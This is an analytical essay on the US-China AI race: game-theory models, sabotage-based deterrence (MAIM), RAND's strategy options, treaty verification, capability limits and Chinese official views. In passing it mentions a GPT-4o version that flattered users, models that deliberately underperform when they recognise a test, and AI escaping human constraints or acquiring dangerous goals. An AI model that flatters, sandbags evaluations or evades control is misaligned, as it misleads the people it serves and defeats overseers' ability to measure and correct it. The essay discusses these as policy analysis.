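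Two RAND papers use similar models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that one of two countries is certain to build AGI. Each country chooses between normal development and faster development with less effort to reduce risk. In the model, countries tend to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste. When the risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model also assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks, so it leaves out the problem of one government being more optimistic than the other.

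*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but in the basic game they sabotage each other, which is worse than a race. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the situation less stable. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation by letting players punish cheats later. One possible explanation is that nobody can punish a state that has already won decisively.

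Root's model allows cooperation once it includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. The two-state game changes similarly as its risk of catastrophe rises. In both, countries restrain themselves because they fear a shared disaster, and they don't have to like each other to do so. But nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk. In a 2023 review that Rendall and colleagues cite, Rose Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI was a large threat to humanity's survival or that it was no threat at all.

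Governments have options besides racing and holding back. Hendrycks and colleagues propose threatening sabotage to deter any bid for dominance, while Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience.

### Whether speed makes the race safer

In her 2025 collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps makes an unusual case for moving quickly. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got and assume the worst. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period if each side could see roughly what the other was doing. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid wars that nobody wants.

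Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a race discourages. For example, Anthropic made cuts to METR's 2026 assessment to avoid helping competitors. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a year or two away, as many forecasters now believe, hurrying would not shorten the period of uncertainty by much.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the next chapter that speed is itself the danger. Companies once held back some new models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks to test them. Brundage accepts that more experienced safety teams account for some of the difference. But companies still released models with faults that testing could have caught, such as a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their policies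 that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

Brundage expects armed forces to come under the same pressure. He describes a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another so fast that people cannot stop the fighting before it does great damage. The name comes from the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. He has better evidence about companies than about armed forces, but governments plan to buy their AI from those companies. He recommends common safety standards, with inspections and rewards for following them, but does not want to end competition.

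### Does talk of a race create one?

Critics of Aschenbrenner who use securitisation theory say his forecast could help bring about what it predicts. If American officials believe that coming second means ruin, they will spend more, keep more secrets and refuse to negotiate. Chinese officials will see this and respond. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears studied how great powers had dealt with threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and climate change. He found that they tended to fail when they treated the problem mainly as a matter of national security. Aschenbrenner's essays fit that pattern because they present China as the main threat.

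The plan to use a lead for safety has a serious problem. The government would first have to convince everyone that losing the race would be fatal, and then, halfway through an intelligence explosion, persuade them that it was safe to stop.

There is some evidence that the idea of a race to superintelligence comes mainly from the United States. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than outsiders and stand to gain from alarm. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in favour of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

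Officials have started to take the race for granted. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) found the phrase "the AI arms race" in a January 2026 directive, in a passage about how the Pentagon should design its computer systems. Singh argues that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is ahead, so the figures come from people who profit from them. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) compares the fear of China to many Americans' mistaken belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. He thinks people who claim that slowing American AI would let China win misread what China can do.

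One objection to keeping quiet about advanced AI is that silence would not stop a rival. Chinese engineers can read the published research on scaling, and Chinese satellites can photograph American data centres. Silence can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

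The critics also overestimate the effect of talking about a race. American companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI without any national project, mainly because they expect to make money. The government has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

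The criticism is stronger against specific statements. Amodei, for example, wrote that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", meaning that America's dominance after the Cold War would become permanent. Katzke and Futerman think statements like this give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. Americans can warn about superintelligence, and even about China, without saying they intend to dominate China permanently.

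### The Manhattan Project as a model

Gibbons writes that people have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. The commission that advises Congress on China used the nuclear comparison in 2024 to call for a race to AGI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

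The comparison with the Manhattan Project is a useful reminder that a government can build something enormous quickly. But Ord (2022) points out that the world is not on the brink of total war, that the new technologies are not weapons, and that companies may do much of the work that governments did in the 1940s. Gibbons adds that much of the danger from AI comes after release, when members of the public use a model to cause harm. Atomic bombs were never released to the public, so a project built around keeping one device secret would be a poor guide to managing a product with over a billion users.

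Some people who want the United States to win the race also reject the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The National Interest (2025) argues that the bomb was really the product of decades of government-funded science, open discussion and cooperation with allies such as Britain, rather than three years of work. On this view, the United States should copy those habits, which fit badly with sealed laboratories. A supporter of a national project could answer that AI has already had its decades of open research, and that the next stage is more like 1942, when the Manhattan Project began.

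The Manhattan Project is also an awkward example for anyone who wants to race, because the United States spent most of the project racing a country that had dropped out. American scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his experts said that a bomb would take three or four years and arrive too late to affect the war. The project also helped the Soviet Union, which stole its secrets through spies and became the main nuclear rival of the United States.

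Starting the Manhattan Project in 1942 was reasonable given the information available to the Americans. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued at full speed, which was harder to justify. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because of that finding, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist who did.

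## Can states deter, outlast or restrain one another?

A government that decides not to race still has to deal with a rival that might. The best-known plan is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Schmidt had led the national commission on AI, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies and works for the Pentagon. Their plan relies mainly on the threat of sabotage. Researchers at RAND replied within days and later developed their own plans, which depend more on withstanding a rival's success than on preventing it.

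### Three policies at once

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three simpler strategies. Leaving developers alone would let terrorists get dangerous models. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could check that the other side had stopped. The United States could not hide a crash programme to monopolise superintelligence, and China would respond before it succeeded.

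The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a combination of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is meant to stop any state from seeking dominance through AI. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and reckless regimes. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, while companies would guard their model weights and train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons. Competitiveness means keeping the country strong, for example by making chips at home in case China attacks Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

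Under this plan, the United States and China would keep competing in ordinary AI, and each would threaten sabotage to stop the other from trying to leap ahead.

### How the threat would work

The threat is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Its main target is an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research and development, not research in which AI only assists. A state that kept control of the result might overpower everyone else, and a state that lost control would endanger everyone, including its own allies. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop a recursion whichever outcome they expect.

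A state will act to stop a rival from building superintelligence only if it believes the rival's lead would disempower it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, takes as its first premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. That means either the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. IAPS adds that the size of the gap matters, and that getting there a week earlier would not be decisive in itself. If China expected to stay close behind, it would have little reason to attack.

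States would rely mostly on spies to notice a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. The data centres are also hard to hide because they are huge and give off a lot of heat. A state that saw something alarming could then respond in steps.

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
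2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders tamper with training data, model weights or software so that the new model turns out badly. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developer may never find out why.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
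5. **Wider hostilities.** The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that powerful states would behave this way with or without a doctrine, and that an explicit one would make the behaviour safer. They argue that each side should know the steps in advance, so that it does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They want countries to build data centres far from cities and develop better cyberattacks, so that nobody needs to use missiles. They also want countries to allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

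The data centres must also remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They add that data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot, and that defending a project against every kind of sabotage would take a long time and make its developer less competitive.

### Punishment and prevention

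MAIM works mainly by prevention, because the rival attacks the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject objections that judge MAIM by nuclear standards. For example, it does not matter much if the victim cannot tell who sabotaged its training run, because the run has failed anyway. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want it to hold for some years, until states can build something more stable.

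Mazarr replies that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace held then because each side was confident that the other could not get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides always to be ready to strike first. The comparison with Iran also overlooks the fact that Iran had no nuclear weapons, so attacking it was far less dangerous than bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be.

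### Where the red line is

Deterrence usually requires a state to communicate a red line and credibly threaten to punish anyone who crosses it. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that MAIM in its original form does not meet these conditions. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, likewise argues that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line.

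Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a red line, and that deterrence can work even if the line is imprecise. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the threat.

Recursive self-improvement might begin without any visible event, whereas everyone would notice a power grid failure. Anthropic needed its own internal messages and work records to estimate how much of its research Claude was leading, and even METR's staff, working inside the company, could not say with much confidence how much AI had sped up its progress. A foreign intelligence service would have to produce an estimate at least as good from outside, then persuade its leaders to risk a war on the basis of it.

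AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues more broadly that states cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, a state can hardly hide a gigantic data centre, but it could hide what the data centre is doing. A company could move chips from serving customers to running automated researchers, and satellite images would show the same building giving off the same heat. The company could also spread those researchers over many ordinary data centres, since copies of a model can work in different places, though training a large new model is easier on one site.

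The plan also depends on a recursion being slow. David Abecassis of MIRI warns that it might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if those projections are too optimistic. A rival that needed three months to notice a recursion and another month to decide would have eight months left to act if the recursion took a year, but none if it took four months.

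### Sabotage that only delays

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made perhaps the most damaging objection to deterrence by threat of sabotage. A state that gives up its project under threat loses about as much as it would if it carried on and the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

Simple arithmetic shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be to deter a state from racing. Suppose success is worth 100 to the state, the project costs 10, and sabotage stops it with probability *q*. On average, racing is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 10, so it is worthwhile unless the sabotage is at least 90% likely to work. Now suppose successful sabotage also does 50 worth of other damage, for instance to power plants. Racing is then worth 100(1 − *q*) − 50*q* − 10, and a 60% chance of successful sabotage is enough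 to deter it. Adding this punishment makes the threat much more effective, but carrying it out could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state that will not give up. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research. It might choose a less dangerous method to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignores every warning, its rivals will at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a real government would persist under these pressures.

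A delay may also be worth having. Around 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and carried on. AI may be even harder to set back for long, because a developer that loses its chips still has its methods and can keep copies of its weights elsewhere. But chips take time to replace, and a year's delay could matter a great deal if both governments used it to negotiate.

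### Escalation to war

The RAND commentary warns that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides study each other's AI with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible at the highest level of escalation. A state might also speed up its AI development, hoping to become strong enough to prevent an attack before its rival launched one.

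Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the pursuit of superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even without the doctrine. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes the bid for dominance, and that sabotage is self-defence.

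Governments would fear sabotage even without a doctrine that promises it, but the doctrine changes how they interpret events. Cooling systems and training runs often fail. A government that has heard its rival promise covert sabotage will suspect an attack whenever such a failure hits an important project. Better cyber tools have made the lower steps of the escalation ladder more plausible since 2025. AISI's tests showed that AI can break into a well-protected network for a few hundred dollars. That low price makes missiles less necessary, but it also makes sabotage cheap enough for a state to try on weak evidence.

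MAIM is most convincing as a description of what a frightened government might do. To work as a policy, it requires good intelligence and limits that both sides understand. Two governments that could achieve both might be able to agree on something better than sabotage.

### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr bases his proposed strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, on the view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps rather than one leap. He expects some abilities to appear years before others, and discoveries to take a long time to become products or weapons. If so, no country will suddenly gain complete dominance, and the more pressing danger is a series of separate disasters, such as a terrorist's virus, a cyberattack on the power grid or an AI that escapes control.

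His strategy has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, including biological terrorism. The United States would make foreign AI a leading target for its intelligence agencies. It would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would prepare to absorb attacks and accidents by protecting critical infrastructure, improving cybersecurity, dispersing its data centres and building spare capacity.

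The promises are the weakest part, since a state could break them on the day it decided to attack. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, but he thinks they would still give both sides something to build on. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026, in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, also make his gradual path look less certain. But his argument depends less on the pace of research, which can accelerate suddenly, than on the pace of weapons and factories, which take years to follow.

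Under MAIM, which Hendrycks advocates, a data centre should be vulnerable so that rivals do not panic about what goes on inside, whereas under Resilient Equilibrium its owner should protect it well enough that nobody is tempted to attack. A government cannot easily do both, and a rival may find it hard to tell whether a bunker protects an ordinary cloud service or a secret bid for dominance.

### Riding out a breakthrough

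In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller take the idea of resilience further. Mueller also co-wrote RAND's reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their goal is for the United States to survive the race to AGI whichever way it goes, rather than to win it or slow it down.

Their model is the Cold War, when the superpowers learned to build nuclear forces that could survive an attack. In the 1950s, American bombers stood in the open on a few dozen airfields, so in a crisis each side had a reason to launch before it lost its weapons. Once the United States had missiles in concrete silos and aboard submarines, its leaders could wait to see whether a warning was real.

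The same reasoning applies to a rival's AI breakthrough. Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that its rival will soon make one, which would do the government 100 units of harm. A preventive attack would do it 20 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is 30, so attacking looks better. If preparation cuts the harm from a breakthrough to 50, the expected harm from waiting falls to 15 and the government should hold back, even though nothing has changed on the rival's side.

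Frelinger and Mueller would prepare by making the American AI industry resilient enough to keep working through an attack, and by developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly as they appear. The second is harder because nobody knows what those weapons will be. Their strategy cannot work against a rival whose AI can defeat every possible defence. It is much more promising if Fearon is right that nuclear forces can survive, because a secure deterrent already protects a country from the worst case.

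AGI Rideout has a gap concerning China. Better American defences reassure American leaders, but not Chinese leaders who fear an American breakthrough. Those defences could even alarm Chinese leaders, since a country that can withstand retaliation has less to lose by attacking. The Cold War became more stable after both superpowers could survive a first strike. The equivalent for AI would be for China to be able to ride out a breakthrough too, and few American politicians would want to help it do so.

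Resilience also helps a country when there is no crisis. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country can lose the race to AGI and still come out ahead if it handles accidents better. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in a complicated system whose parts affect one another quickly, however good its safety devices are. AI agents are entering many such systems, and in a survey Jackson cites, only one in five companies using AI said they had mature rules for governing autonomous agents.

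The benefit that counts for a country is what remains after subtracting the damage. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 units a year to any country that has it. The leader gets it two years early but loses 40 units a year to accidents, misuse and disruption. A more careful follower loses 20. Eight years after the leader gets advanced AI, both countries have gained a total of 480 units, and from then on the follower is ahead.

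The example assumes that the leader does not use those two years to stop the follower or to build something much better, but believers in a decisive advantage expect the leader to do just that. Jackson limits his argument to futures between extreme abundance and extinction. In those futures, it gives a government a selfish reason to care about safety, which is useful because appeals to humanity's common interest have had little effect on the race so far.

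### Keeping every strategy available

By September 2026 RAND had stopped looking for one best plan and instead recommended a strategy called Freedom of Action, in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. Under this strategy, the government would spend money now so that it could still choose between very different strategies later. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises the seven strategies that RAND considers.

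Three of the approaches assume that people can live alongside very advanced AI. Under Dominance, the United States leads and suppresses other countries' programmes. Under Co-Development, the United States builds safe superintelligence with a consortium that includes China, using pooled computing power and shared monitoring. Preparedness relies on looser coordination, with voluntary commitments, outside testing, incident reporting and the capacity to recover from incidents.

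Another three strategies try to prevent dangerous AI or to survive it. Moratorium is a verified global halt to AI development above set thresholds. Deterrence goes much further than MAIM, because the United States would stop its own frontier development and use all its national power to prevent foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary. If everything else fails, Continuity of Society would have the government build scattered, self-sufficient settlements that could hold out against AI.

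The last strategy, Acceleration, is based on the assumption that restricting AI is more dangerous than AI itself. Its supporters expect markets and rapid trial and error to make AI safe, because they think a product has to be safe to be useful.

RAND's choice between these depends on five uncertainties. The table sets out which strategies each answer favours.

| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
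| Is AI close to being so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits? | Moratorium or Preparedness, to buy time and build defences | Acceleration |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Dominance, Co-Development, Preparedness or Acceleration | Moratorium, Deterrence or, at worst, Continuity of Society |
| Can countries cooperate to restrain AI? | Moratorium or Co-Development | Restraint only through force, as in Deterrence |
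| Can one country gain a decisive strategic advantage? | Dominance, if the United States is confident of keeping the advantage | Strategies that do not need one country to dictate terms |
| Can governments suppress AI programmes through control of the technology? | Deterrence | Preparedness, since others can press ahead regardless |

The fourth row explains much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics. He was confident that one country could gain a decisive advantage and that countries could not restrain themselves, which leaves Dominance as the obvious choice. Someone who believes the opposite on both points will hold a position close to Mazarr's or that of treaty supporters, even if they agree with Aschenbrenner about how fast AI will improve.

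According to Clark, RAND would invest in four areas to keep the strategies available. The first is a society in which people keep meaningful control alongside AI, an idea close to the "ecosystem" that Predd and colleagues had proposed. The others are a system for monitoring AI at home and abroad, national-security agencies that can use AI and cope with it, and citizens, companies and officials who know enough to respond in an emergency.

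Some of these investments are useful under almost any strategy. A government needs to know where the world's AI chips are whether it wants to verify a treaty, sabotage a rival or stay ahead. Other investments conflict with each other. A government that builds the ability to suppress foreign programmes will find it harder to persuade China to pool computing power. If automated AI research arrives in 2027, some options will also become unavailable before the government has decided whether it wants them.

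Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks American policy in 2026 mostly resembles Acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes, headlights or seatbelts.

### What a verified halt would have to check

Several groups have argued for agreed limits. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In a simple game-theory model of the race, restraint is rational only if both governments think the risk of catastrophe is high enough and each expects the other to comply. Inspections can strengthen that expectation.

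The inspectors would need to find out four things.

| What to check | Possible methods | Ways to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Where the advanced chips are | Factory and sales records, chips that report their location | Smuggling, undeclared chip factories |
| Whether there are secret data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, spies, informants | Many small sites, or sites inside other industrial plants |
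| What the declared chips are doing | Inspectors on site, records of computations, AI that examines code without revealing it | Disguising training or automated research as customer use |
| Whether anyone is developing better algorithms | Interviews with researchers, protection for informants | Small secret teams |

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, "An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence". It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed, and inspectors would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so anyone trying to break the limit sooner would need many more chips.

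Better algorithms would gradually make this limit useless. If algorithms kept becoming about three times as efficient each year, a developer could match GPT-4 within the limit in less than three years, and go well beyond it after that. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient AI. This is by far the hardest part to enforce, because researchers can develop a new algorithm without a factory and remember it.

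The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, written by a group that includes several contributors to *AI 2027*, proposes a different kind of agreement. It describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a balance in which they could destroy one another's computing power. This combines an agreement with a threat much like MAIM's. Publishing all research removes the advantage of secret methods and much of the fear that a rival is about to leap ahead. But it also gives the best methods to anyone running a hidden project, so the limits on chips would have to work well.

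Hendrycks and Khoja think there is another reason to combine threats with treaties. States are reluctant to accept inspections, and the prospect of sabotage might persuade them. They also doubt that wary rivals would agree to a halt unless someone could detect a violation and stop it. This is a fair criticism of a purely voluntary moratorium, though the threat of sabotage could just as well persuade a government to hide its work.

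A country could also slow down alone. In the autumn of 2026, after several incidents with misaligned AI agents, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for "pacing" the frontier. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, takes this to mean running AI research below its maximum speed, perhaps by capping the computing power it uses, while continuing to sell AI. He argues that the United States could do this and stay ahead because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries used the same share for research, the United States could cut its research computing by almost nine-tenths before it fell to China's level. But several competing companies share the American total, and Chinese developers could still copy their discoveries.

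### Limits that rise with safety

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that these limits move over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their plan is more flexible than a halt because companies could continue as safety research caught up, but companies would need a way to measure a model's capability.

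OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or piece of a word, gives a probability to every possible continuation. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the continuations that actually came next:

Perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of those probabilities)

If the model gave the right word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, the same as if it were guessing at random among ten words. A lower number is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and there is no obvious point at which all models reach a perfect score. An inspector could also calculate it on a text that the developer had never seen.

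Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. For example, a developer could lower the probability its model gives its first choice without changing that choice. If the right word's probability falls from 80% to 50%, perplexity rises from 1.25 to 2, which makes the model look much weaker.

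Kaplan also warned that a perplexity limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. Many safety researchers trust this training method least, and it is how Agent-4 acquires its dangerous goals in *AI 2027*.

Perplexity also has no natural threshold that marks when AI exceeds human ability. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of text better than people, although those models could do very little useful work. A limit based on practical tasks, such as how much AI research a model can do alone, would come closer to what OpenAI wants to control. Such tests are slower and more expensive, and a model that recognises that it is being tested can deliberately do badly.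 Somebody would also have to decide whether a company's safeguards were good enough for it to pass the next limit, and the companies would benefit from quick approval.

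## Is China in the same race, and what keeps it behind?

The Chinese government's main plan for AI is to get the whole economy using it. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI+" policy that aims for over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The policy set no target for superintelligence. The American security argument depends on a rival that wants superintelligence and is close enough to build it soon.

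### What the government wants

环球网, the website of the *Global Times*, lists the policy's priorities as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. In 红旗文稿's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in a Communist Party theory magazine, Yang Jianlei calls AI a new production tool with no will of its own. Yang thinks China's strengths are plentiful electricity, a complete industrial base, millions of factories for trying out AI, abundant data, and a state that can concentrate resources. Most of these strengths help a country use AI more than they help it invent something new. Yang admits China still depends on foreign suppliers for high-end training chips and is better at following than at leading.

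Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different direction of Chinese developers both to constraints on their industry and to Beijing's policy. Which cause is stronger affects what these developers would do with more chips. A company that builds cheap, efficient models only because it lacks chips would pursue superintelligence as soon as it got them, while one that follows the government's priorities might use them to serve factories. Both causes are at work, and nobody can separate their effects while chips remain scarce.

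Some influential Chinese writers also think the Americans are making a mistake. The political economist Di Dongsheng expects the American "AI bubble" to burst, according to the introduction to an English translation of his essay, *China's AI Strategy*. If the Chinese government agreed with him, it would have little reason to copy the United States.

The Party has its own reason for caution. Puel argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. Beijing dismissed the American alarm of September 2026 as fearmongering. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

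All this makes a Chinese Manhattan Project look unlikely, unless it is secret. But a focus on adoption does not rule out ambitious research. The plans for 2026–2030 also call for faster breakthroughs in basic AI theory and core technology, as Chen (陈, 2026) explains in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*.

### What the laboratories want

Chinese AI companies are more openly ambitious than the government. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI now appeared inevitable and would lead to a superintelligence capable of "self-iteration and continuous evolution", according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Wu was the first head of an established Chinese technology giant to talk this way in public. His audience included customers of Alibaba's cloud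 business, which sells the computing power that superintelligence would need.

Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, was more restrained that same month. He said superintelligence was too vague to date precisely, and he expected AI to surpass people only in some respects by 2030, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025).

By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects these statements and concludes that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If that is right, they are working on recursive self-improvement without expecting an intelligence explosion. Companies that think this way will see a six-month lag as a commercial problem and will worry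 less about losing control.

"Fully self-training" could also mean several things. A model that writes its own practice problems and grades its own answers is training itself, but people may still design the method, choose the experiments and decide what to do next. Zhipu's phrase describes what the company hopes to build, not a measurement like Anthropic's figure of 26%.

Aschenbrenner's argument has reached the Chinese public too. Yu's column on the news site Sina, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (余, 2026), explained *Situational Awareness* that August, including its claim that automated researchers could do ten years' work in one.

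### A warning in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published a long article on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

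The translation is open to some doubt, though the choice of word probably makes little difference. Yu's term for an intelligence explosion is 智能爆炸, whose last two characters describe a bomb going off. Qing Yuan wrote 智能爆发, which can also mean a sudden burst or outbreak, and jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers understood it in that looser sense. But the rest of the sentence is about AI developing unexpected goals, which is the usual argument about losing control, and elsewhere Qing Yuan describes advanced agents as continuously evolving by themselves.

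It is harder to judge how far the article reflects the leadership's views. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's editors evidently stood by the sentence, because 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated it on the journal's website eleven days later.

Others may read the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the text gives them some support. Qing Yuan quotes Xi at length but does not attribute this warning to him. The official account of Xi's July speech on AI, 新华社's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), calls for safe and controllable AI but does not mention an intelligence explosion or human extinction. The warning is only one sentence in a passage that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on power grids and autonomous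 weapons. The idea has become respectable enough for the Party's leading journal to print, but that does not mean Xi accepts it.

Qing Yuan does not propose slowing down either. The article recommends sharing AI safety tools and cooperating internationally first on uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. None of these measures would restrain a laboratory that was automating its research. The article also blames "certain countries" for damaging trust through repeated export controls, so its warning about AI is also a complaint about American policy.

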